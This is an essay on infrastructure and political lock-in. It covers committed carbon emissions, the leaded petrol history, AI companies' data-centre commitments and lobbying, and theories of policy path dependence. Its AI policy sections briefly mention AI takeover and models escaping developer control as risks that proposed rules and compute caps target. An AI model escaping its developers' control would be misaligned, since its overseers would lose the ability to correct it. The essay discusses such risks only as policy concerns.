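Carbon lock-in, the continued dependence on technologies that emit carbon dioxide, is the best-measured case of infrastructure lock-in because researchers can count the world's power stations, look up their ages and estimate how much fuel they will burn.

Seto and colleagues distinguish three types of lock-in. Infrastructural and technological lock-in comes from power stations, vehicles and factories, and from buildings and street layouts that fix how much energy people need. Institutional lock-in comes from the laws, organisations and ways of making decisions that shape energy production and use. Behavioural lock-in comes from habits and social norms. The types reinforce one another. In a suburb with wide roads and distant shops, for example, residents get used to driving, and councillors who want their votes provide more parking. A new bus service might then attract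 few passengers even if it ran on time.

Most of the numbers concern infrastructure. In 2010 researchers introduced the idea of committed emissions, meaning the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if its owners run it for its expected lifetime. The calculation adds up, for every power station, vehicle and factory:

annual emissions × (expected lifetime − present age)

The researchers estimated that existing equipment will emit 496 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly half of it from power stations. They counted no future emissions from equipment that had already outlived its expected lifetime. Seto and colleagues also report that about 6 gigawatts of new coal-fired capacity, or 12 gigawatts of gas, commits the world to another billion tonnes.

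Estimates of committed emissions, the future emissions expected from existing infrastructure, depend heavily on the lifetime that researchers assume. One study of power stations found committed emissions of 98 billion tonnes if each station lasted 20 years, 307 billion if it lasted 40, and 578 billion if it lasted 60. Doubling the lifetime from 20 to 40 years roughly tripled the total because it added years to newer stations and included older ones that the shorter lifetime treated as already retired. For example, suppose one station is 5 years old, another is 25, and each emits one tonne a year. With a 20-year lifetime, the newer station has 15 tonnes left to emit and the older one has none. With a 40-year lifetime, they have 35 and 15 tonnes left, or 50 in all.

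In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, estimated that existing fossil-fuel infrastructure had committed the world to about 660 billion tonnes of emissions, more than the roughly 510 billion tonnes in its scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C.

Owners and governments partly decide how long equipment lasts, so a commitment of this kind is not a forecast. Seto and colleagues note that people replace phones and computers well before the devices stop working. In that sense, the gap between 98 and 578 billion tonnes measures how much difference policy could still make, though it does not measure the cost.

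*Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson, Kartha and colleagues, 2015) also estimates the carbon price at which running existing equipment would cost as much as building and running a clean replacement. In the earlier example of an old power station that costs 40 to run and would cost 50 to replace, the carbon price would have to add 10 to the running cost. The estimate was up to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide for coal-fired stations and more than $1,000 for petrol and diesel cars. Cheaper batteries and solar panels have probably lowered both figures since.

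Coal-fired power stations and cars seem to need different policies. A moderate carbon price could close many coal stations early, while waiting for them to wear out could take half a century. Scrapping working cars is extremely expensive for the emissions it saves, but cars have much shorter lives, so a government can get most of the benefit by controlling which ones people buy next. Erickson and colleagues found that lock-in was greatest worldwide for coal-fired power stations, gas-fired power stations and vehicles, but they could rate resistance from sources such as subsidies, social norms and political influence only as high, medium or low.

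### Technological momentum

The American historian Thomas Hughes studied how electricity networks grew, and he thought that much of their resistance to change came from the people and organisations around the machines. He described a large technical system as machines together with companies, government agencies, professional societies and universities, all moving in a particular direction. He called this technological momentum. An electricity system includes the engineers who know how to run it, the banks that lend to it and the colleges that train new engineers. Most of them would remain in place even if every generator were replaced at once.

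Hughes proposed that large technological systems pass through overlapping phases. Inventors develop a technology, others carry it to new places, the system grows, and it acquires momentum and a style that reflects local geography, law and culture. He thought only something as drastic as a war could deflect a system with momentum. The historian Richard Hirsh partly disagreed, arguing that social movements and regulation can also deflect one when technology is changing too.

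In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018) describe what can happen to a system after Hughes's phases. A mature system may adapt while its managers remain in control, as when railways or electricity grids connect across borders. Their control may instead be challenged, either through gradual drift, as in South African electricity, or through a crisis, as in British railways. A system may also stagnate and decline, as electric trams did in the United States and coal did in Britain.

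Momentum is harder to test than committed emissions. Nobody can measure how much momentum a professional society adds, and a historian can easily see momentum in any system that happened to survive. Sovacool and colleagues concede that work in this tradition may focus too much on successful system-builders and too little on conflict and failure. Their examples of decline still show that size and age are not enough to protect a system. British coal declined despite its mines, railways, unions and trained workforce.

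A government that compensates a power station's owner has dealt with the stranded capital, but it still has to find work for the engineers and may still rely on them for advice about what to build next. Accounts of a single power station leave out this problem.

### What AI companies have committed to

AI data centres are in Hughes's growth phase. In October 2026 Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounted for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier. About $1.3 trillion of the five companies' total was for leases that had not yet begun, some running for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion was for other orders.

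The total is only a rough guide to AI spending. It includes consumer hardware at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, and the companies report their commitments differently. It also excludes existing leases and debt, as IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) points out.

A long contract can create a stranded asset before construction starts. In the example of the plant that costs 100, the owner could still walk away before building it and lose only the hoped-for profit. A company that has promised to pay rent for 20 years no longer has that option, even if the building doesn't exist yet.

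Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how hard it can be to tell from a contract how free a company is to leave. Meta agreed to rent it for four years from 2029, for about $12.3 billion, with options to extend to 20 years. But it also promised to cover bondholders' losses if it leaves before the 20 years are up, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* analysis. Meta thinks it is unlikely to have to pay and does not record the guarantee as a liability.

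Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies heavily on other companies' data centres. In November 2026 it disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and stretching to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). A week earlier it had reported $895.4 billion in obligations and estimated that it would pay a further $150 billion to $175 billion for computing outside that total (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

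About $214 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments came with conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The investment site inter.capital describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If that is correct, the contract could cost up to $45 billion, but at any given time Anthropic is bound to pay only about $3.75 billion more.

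The parts of a data centre last for very different lengths of time. In their accounts, large technology companies have usually spread the cost of servers over about five or six years and the cost of buildings over decades. The power stations that supply data centres can also last for decades. A company may therefore replace its chips several times inside one building, with a chance to change course each time.

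Chips are also expensive to leave idle because their useful lives are short. A one-year pause wastes a fifth of the life of a chip that is useful for five years, but only a thirtieth of the life of a building that lasts 30. A company might therefore fight hard against a sudden halt but have much less to lose from a rule that applies to its next generation of chips.

The choice of power supply for data centres may matter for longer than the choice of chips. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey projection that the world's data centres will need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023. If new gas stations met all of that increase and ran as much as earlier ones, they would commit the world to roughly 9 to 13 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Solar, wind or nuclear power would avoid most of those emissions.

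### Does the spending obstruct safety rules?

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues that investors and builders may fix the course of AI before governments respond. The argument is conceptual, and Herrera does not test it. It is plausible for rules that limit large-scale computing but much less so for rules about which models may run, because data centres are specific to large-scale computing but not to any particular AI model. The same data centre can run a model whether or not it has passed a safety test.

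If the plant that costs 100 is a data centre, it still has 150 in returns to come after five years. A safety-testing requirement that costs 1 a year would reduce those returns by 15 over the remaining 15 years. A limit on total computing that shut half the machines would reduce them by 75, and a ban would eliminate them. Conduct rules can still be costly if they keep a company's most profitable model off the market, but the data centre's owner can earn money from another model.

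In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a rule that slows AI development while keeping the machines in use. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and companies would then shift computing from making models more capable to serving customers and researching safety. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of computing and serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, while the share of idle machines stays at 7 per cent.

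Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the extra time to set up stronger rules.

The proposal would strand little equipment only if customers wanted the extra computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Moving a large part of that research capacity to customers would multiply the supply available to them. Prices might then have to fall sharply, and customers might want less computing if new models improved more slowly.

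The commitments also put pressure on Anthropic to keep growing. Kahn reports that the company owes much of the money regardless of how much its AI is used, while many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations. According to EconoTimes, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate, and it owed $70.7 billion under its commitments over the following 12 months. It expected the commitments to cost $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If that total includes the first year, the remainder averages about $117 billion a year.

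A pause that froze revenue would hurt Anthropic but not bankrupt it at once, since it had $131 billion on hand, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). But if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level and the company had to honour every commitment, the money would run out before 2030.

Investors have opposed limits on building data centres. In November 2026, Larry Fink of the investment company BlackRock and Ken Griffin of the hedge fund Citadel warned that halting construction could damage economic growth and America's technological position, according to the Korean journalist 김 (2026) in *AI 데이터센터 막으면 미국 경제 멈춘다*. Dorsey and Wagoner (2026) likewise argue in *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms* that America must keep building to stay ahead in AI. Both warnings concern construction, where the potential losses are largest, and neither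 is good evidence that owners will resist safety tests. Dorsey and Wagoner's argument also rests on rivalry with other countries, which would exist even if no one had yet spent anything on data centres.

But in September 2026 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the most heavily committed companies, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Other major developers supported the call, White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. In August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

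Amodei followed this with proposals for legislation in November. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with employee-level access, and a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. Most of these would leave data centres running, so support for them is consistent with the idea that owners object less to rules that strand less of their investment, though Amodei's stated reason is safety.

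A company can easily support a slowdown in public until it has to give something up. Mowshowitz concluded from the share-offering documents that Anthropic would not slow down alone and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research. A company with no long-term contracts would have the same fear, so rivalry explains much of this reluctance. The contracts add to it, because a company that loses customers during a pause still has to pay for the machines.

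Voters are still restricting new building despite the money involved. *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a November 2026 Bloomberg Economics count of 46 local ballot measures on data centres that had passed or were on course to pass, including at least 17 outright bans on large ones. Such bans do little to control how a company trains or tests its models, and builders may go elsewhere. Rike and Buchanan still expect much new capacity to open in 2027, but they think construction for 2028 and later is uncertain. Meta's lease on Hyperion begins in 2029, so some of the companies' commitments already extend into the period that voters could still affect.

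## How industries defend the rules they have grown up under

To block a rule that would strand its assets, a company has to win politically, often against a public that would gain more in total than the company would lose. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group tends to win such contests when each member has a lot at stake.

Suppose a rule would cost ten companies $10 million each and give ten million people a benefit worth $20 each. Its total benefit would be $200 million, twice its total cost. If a $5 million campaign could stop the rule, one company could pay for the whole campaign and still save $5 million. The public could fund a rival campaign for 50 cents each, but everyone would get the benefit whether or not they paid, so most people wouldn't pay. Olson expected large groups to stay unorganised unless they could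 compel members to pay or offer them something only members receive, such as insurance.

Existing policy adds to the imbalance by creating its own supporters, an effect that political scientists call policy feedback. E. E. Schattschneider, who studied American tariffs in the 1930s, noticed that the industries a tariff protected grew and defended it, while those it hurt had fewer and fewer resources to oppose it. Having no rule has much the same effect, because an industry whose product is unregulated gains employees, customers and suppliers who will later defend it.

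Firms also hold much of the information that regulators need, such as what a substitute would cost. The makers of leaded petrol had all these advantages and held off federal limits in the United States for about fifty years.

### Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment and wastes power. Ethanol also prevented knock, but only in much larger amounts, and General Motors could not patent it. Sales of leaded petrol began in 1923.

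In 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil refinery died and dozens went to hospital after convulsions, according to Arab News' *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*. Workers also died at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey. Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recount in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* that the industry blamed the victims for careless work. They later drafted that regulation, so they are well informed but not neutral.

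The US Surgeon General held a conference on the petrol additive tetraethyl lead on 20 May 1925, and its makers suspended sales. A month earlier Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". He told the conference that 999 out of 1,000 doctors would fail to recognise lead poisoning in someone who had inhaled the lead, according to Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*.

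A committee then examined drivers and garage workers in Ohio for several months. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that wider use might change that conclusion. It asked for further study at public expense, but Congress did not pay for any. Sales resumed, and by 1950 almost all American petrol contained lead.

The industry became the main funder of research on lead and health, and it could stop scientists from publishing without its approval. Most studies before the early 1970s favoured the industry. The best-known challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He used a mass spectrometer in a laboratory clean enough to keep stray lead out of his samples. In 1965 he estimated that Americans typically carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies.

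By the early 1970s American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year. City air often held more than 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, and roadside dust held thousands of parts per million. Lead also disabled catalytic converters, which carmakers had chosen to meet new limits on other exhaust fumes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore required a supply of nearly lead-free petrol for new cars, with at most 0.05 grams of lead per gallon instead of up to 4. Older cars would keep burning leaded petrol for years, so in December 1973 the agency also issued a limit to protect health, aiming to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65 per cent between 1971 and 1980.

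The industry fought hard against the EPA's limit on lead in gasoline. A lobbyist for one manufacturer offered Hanson a job at much higher pay, and another manufacturer's lawsuit put Bridbord through two days of sworn testimony. A delegation told the head of the EPA that lead was an essential mineral for growth. Critics warned that the rule might close as many as 50 refineries, but only one, which was small and old, was said to have closed because of it. Three appeal judges set the limit aside in January 1975. The full court restored it in March 1976, more than two years after the agency had issued it.

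The EPA sped up the phase-out of leaded petrol in 1986, and American sales for road vehicles ended in 1996. Between the late 1970s and 1999–2002, the share of young American children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98 per cent. Changes in food and paint contributed, but the fall in blood lead closely tracked the decline in leaded petrol use.

Other countries took longer. Around 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme began campaigning against leaded petrol, 117 countries still used it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide*. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021. The UN programme estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and saves the world economy $2.45 trillion, Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of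 lead use in gasoline* reported. These estimates come from models, so they are less certain than the measured fall in children's blood lead.

### Ignorance, lobbying and dependence on lead

Real ignorance caused some of the delay. Mielke points out that before the 1940s nobody could measure small enough amounts of lead to study its wider effects. In the 1950s and 1960s doctors mostly saw children poisoned by lead paint, who had 60 to 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood or more. Many health officials feared that a campaign about petrol would take money from the campaign about paint. Because leaded petrol was used everywhere, virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms per decilitre, and researchers could not identify effects at lower levels until the phase-out had begun.

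Some opponents of the 1973 rule had no stake in lead. Elliot Richardson, the health secretary, wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the general public. Bridbord and Hanson suspect that his department also resented sharing its responsibilities with a new agency. In *The Polluters*, a review of a history of industrial pollution, Howard (2011) likewise notes that many of the scientists who enabled polluters meant well and thought they knew best.

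But the industry prolonged the ignorance by controlling the research. It also attacked Patterson so publicly that the EPA avoided relying on his work, partly because it feared losing in court. Lobbying was easier before 1970, when no federal agency had clear authority to protect the public from environmental hazards.

Refineries and high-compression engines had also come to rely on lead, so an overnight ban would have been expensive. The oil embargo of 1973 made any rule that might increase oil use look politically impossible. Catalytic converters then reversed the dependence on lead and turned policy feedback against it. From 1975 most new cars needed unleaded petrol, which gave refiners a growing market for it and carmakers a reason to want lead gone. General Motors had already sold its share of the additive's manufacturer in 1962.

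Leaded petrol continued to sell in America for two decades after 1975 largely because of inertia, since anyone designing cars and refineries from scratch by then would have left lead out. Ignorance explains even less of the use that remained in 2002. Inger Andersen, the head of the UN Environment Programme, recalled that its campaign against leaded petrol had faced court cases in America and Britain and threats against local partners.

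### What AI companies spend on AI policy

Unlike the lead industry, which was defending a product it had sold for decades, AI companies have built up their political operations while most of the law on AI is still unwritten. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Much of the growth came from the newer companies. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as before, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report.

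These sums are tiny beside the money at stake, as in Olson's argument. The $7.5 million was less than 0.05 per cent of the quarter's revenue at Anthropic alone.

Election spending is much larger and goes mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

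AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to groups of this kind before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Neither total measures what campaigns spent on advertisements made with AI. A candidate who buys such an advertisement, which might be about taxes or immigration, is not trying to change AI law.

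The spending had little visible effect. In a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won.

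In 2025 a much less organised public had already won on a bigger question, which Olson's reasoning alone would not have predicted. Large technology companies supported a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* credits the arguments that worker and consumer advocates made against overriding the states.

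### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block an AI model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Independent evaluators would inspect AI companies and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings.

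Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

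The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not mention the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would override laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois, and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model.

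Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that do AI research. Overriding state laws is also contentious in itself. Bullock (2026) had argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the proposed Great American AI Act was the best federal framework yet, but that it overrode so many state laws that it would do more harm than good as written.

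Policy feedback could make a weak law of this kind hard to strengthen. Only Congress could require stricter audits, and evaluators who had built their businesses on cheap ones would have a reason to oppose the change.

Anthropic first defended its proposals as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, gave a longer answer, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and disputes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said lawmakers had wanted to see the company's existing proposals as a bill, and that the damage thresholds came from California law. He argued that the courts should have a meaningful role because a government could abuse the power to halt a model. But he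 agreed that the thresholds probably needed another look, and promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators.

In December Amodei said his staff had gone beyond their task and he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

Mowshowitz takes the risk of abuse seriously but thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. He argues that mistakes with advanced AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model immediately and defend the decision in court afterwards. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that the executive branch has targeted and that now wants to protect itself. A company with no data centres or long-term contracts might have the same fear, so the draft is weak evidence that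 sunk investment is blocking regulation.

### How to tell whether lobbying changed an outcome

Firms sometimes seek regulation, as the chemical company DuPont eventually did for the gases that damage the ozone layer. Their motives may be mixed, since a national rule can be cheaper to follow than fifty state rules, and a strict rule may burden smaller rivals more. Even so, AI companies' political spending should not all be counted as opposition to regulation.

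Industry objections can also be correct. In 1972, the EPA based its first proposal to regulate lead on an equation linking lead in the air to lead in the blood. Companies attacked the evidence for that link, and independent scientists agreed that the equation had serious limitations. The companies changed the regulation partly by exposing this weakness. The agency rebuilt its case around children who swallowed contaminated dirt and dust, and a court upheld the new version.

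Spending totals are poor evidence of influence because groups often back candidates who already agree with them or who would win anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October 2026. A donor who backs a safe candidate may gain access to a future legislator, but the candidate's victory is not evidence that the money changed the result.

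Better studies would compare what happened with what would have happened without the lobbying. Researchers could compare the later votes of candidates who narrowly won with a group's support to those of similar candidates who won without it. They could also compare drafts of a law from before and after a company met with the drafters, and look for wording that appeared first in the company's proposals. Internal documents would help show whether legislators changed their minds or had already decided.

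Criminal cases sometimes reveal such documents. In 2010 Innospec, a manufacturer of tetraethyl lead, pleaded guilty in American and British courts to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to secure sales. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence of improper influence than the total an industry spends on lobbying, but to measure the delay, researchers would still need to know when each country would otherwise have stopped buying the additive.

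A bill in the US Senate may offer a similar test for AI. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that sources in September 2026 described a safety bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators were later close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Punchbowl's sources, cited in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*. If that is right, a single company delayed a bipartisan bill, but it might have wanted either stronger or weaker rules. The successive drafts, with Anthropic's comments on each, would show which.

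## Why agencies and legislatures are slow to change course

An agency can be slow to act on a danger even when no company is lobbying it. In 1979 the EPA announced that it might restrict asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral fibre that most scientists had accepted as a cause of cancer since the 1960s. The agency took ten years to issue a ban, a court struck the ban down two years later, and the agency did not issue another under the same law until 2024. Manufacturers fought the original ban, but *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) traces much of its failure to disputes and decisions inside the government.

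### Why officials hesitate

An agency can use only the powers that legislators gave it, and legislators usually had an earlier problem in mind. Two agencies may each have authority over only part of a new danger. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration was responsible for protecting factory workers from asbestos, but asbestos also harmed people outside the workplace. Rothschild found in archival documents that the EPA and the White House budget office disagreed about which agency should deal with it. Such disputes can last for years without anyone having to argue that the danger is acceptable.

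Agencies also hire people for the work they already do. If an agency employs 100 boiler inspectors and a new danger requires toxicologists, its head has to ask legislators for more money or cut inspections that still prevent explosions. The inspectors' training is a switching cost, as it was for the QWERTY typists. Their routines are also valuable because companies can plan around consistent decisions.

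Officials may expect more blame for acting than for waiting. Suppose a product will do 100 units of harm if it is dangerous, and restricting it will do 20 units of harm whether or not it is dangerous. Restriction is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 20 per cent. But the official in charge might expect 6 units of blame for restricting a harmless product, because the company and its workers will know who cost them money, and only 2 units for leaving a dangerous product on sale, because the victims may fall ill decades later.

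If *p* is the chance that the product is dangerous, restricting it brings expected blame of 6(1 − *p*) and waiting brings 2*p*. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore wait until *p* exceeds 75 per cent. When *p* is between 20 and 75 per cent, a restriction would benefit the public, but the official has reason not to impose it.

Drug regulators often have a reason to approve drugs too slowly, because patients harmed by a newly approved drug are much easier to identify than patients who died waiting for a good one. Officials therefore risk more blame by changing the existing position than by leaving it alone.

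The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce. Without enough evidence, a product stays off the market if the company has to show that it is safe, but stays on sale if an agency has to show that it is dangerous. In the second case, the company also has little reason to pay for studies that could only hurt it.

Agencies also have to defend their rules in court. If a rule takes five years to prepare and has an even chance of surviving, an agency does ten years' work on average for each rule that survives. Cautious officials may respond by collecting more evidence, which delays each rule further, or by avoiding ambitious rules. Court review also stops agencies from imposing large costs on the basis of weak evidence, so some of this delay is worthwhile.

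### Why political arrangements last

Pierson argues that four features of politics make it prone to path dependence. Most political goals require many people to act together, so people tend to join the parties and associations that others have already joined. Laws apply even to people who dislike them, and people build skills, businesses and alliances around those laws. Whoever holds power can rewrite the rules to keep it. Politics is also so complicated that people often can't tell which policy caused which result, and they tend to notice evidence that fits what they already believe.

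As evidence that political organisations last, Pierson cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or 0.5 per cent for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades. The sample leaves out associations that never grew large, so it shows that large organisations often last, but not that most organisations do.

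Markets have similar tendencies, but Pierson thinks they have stronger remedies. A company that keeps selling a bad product loses customers to its rivals, but an agency with a bad rule rarely has any. Investors can profit today from a company's long-term prospects, while a politician who makes a sacrifice now may leave the benefit to a successor. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, dismissed the idea of tackling the state pension system's long-term finances because he did not want to waste "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem" in 2010.

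Politicians also deliberately make some arrangements hard to change. The political scientist Terry Moe, whom Pierson cites, points out that a party creating an agency knows its opponents may soon run the government. It may write rules that constrain them, even though the same rules will constrain the party itself. Such commitments can be useful. For example, a king who gives parliament control over taxation can no longer seize his subjects' wealth at will, so they have more reason to invest.

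Governments can sometimes get everyone to switch at once, as Britain's did when it adopted metric units. Pierson considers this a modest example because the switching costs were fairly low and the main difficulty was coordination. He doubts that governments will often manage it when switching is expensive.

### Veto players and policy drift

A veto player is a person or body who must agree before anyone can change a rule. The political scientist George Tsebelis used the idea to compare countries, and a simple example shows how it works. Suppose that three actors want policy at 3, 5 and 9 on a line, that each prefers points closer to their own ideal, and that all three must agree to any change. Each will accept any point at least as close to their ideal as the existing policy:

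| Actor's ideal | Accepts if policy is now at 4 | Accepts if policy is now at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| 5 | 4 to 6 | 1 to 9 |
| 9 | 4 to 14 | 1 to 17 |
| All three | only 4 | 1 to 5 |

A policy at 4 cannot move, although two of the three actors want it higher. Without the actor at 3, it could rise to any point up to 6.

A rule's effects can still change without anyone's agreement if the world changes while the rule's text stays the same. This is called policy drift. If a legislature had set a fine in dollars in 1976 and never updated it, inflation would have removed more than four-fifths of its value by 2026. A rule that covers only AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing will miss increasingly capable models as developers learn to train them with less.

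If drift carries the policy from 4 to 1, all three actors would accept any point between 1 and 5. The result then depends on who makes the proposal. The actor at 9 would propose 5, and the actor at 3 would propose 3.

Drift does not always lead to agreement, though. If the policy had started at 8 and drifted to 4, the actor at 9 would want to restore it, but the other two would refuse because they would be better off than before. Drift makes agreement possible only when it moves the policy outside the range between 3 and 9. For a catastrophic risk, the existing policy might not become bad for everyone until the catastrophe happens.

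Real veto players can also trade, which the example leaves out. The actor at 3 might accept a policy of 5 in return for a concession on another issue. If the rule expires unless everyone renews it, those who want to keep it have to bargain too.

### How long policies last

If agreement is hard to reach, policy should barely change for long periods and then change a lot at once. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found this pattern in US federal spending. They divided the budget into about 60 categories and calculated the inflation-adjusted percentage change in each from year to year, starting in 1947. Tiny and huge changes were far more common than a bell curve with the same spread would predict, and moderate changes were less common.

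Their measure was kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is high when a few extreme changes account for most of the variation. Suppose one budget changes by 5 per cent every year, rising as often as it falls. Another stays the same in 96 years out of 100, rises by 25 per cent in two and falls by 25 per cent in two. The changes in both budgets have a variance of 25, but their kurtosis is 1 for the first budget and 25 for the second. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

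Baumgartner and Jones attribute the pattern of long stability broken by sudden change partly to limited attention, since legislators ignore most subjects until a crisis or campaign forces one onto the agenda. Wars and disasters could cause sudden budget changes even in a government that responded perfectly to events. But Jones and colleagues found that the pattern was stronger in lawmaking and budgets, where change needs many people's agreement, than in election results or news coverage. Outside events alone would not easily explain that difference. The budget data still can't show whether a programme stayed the same because it was hard to change or because it was satisfactory.

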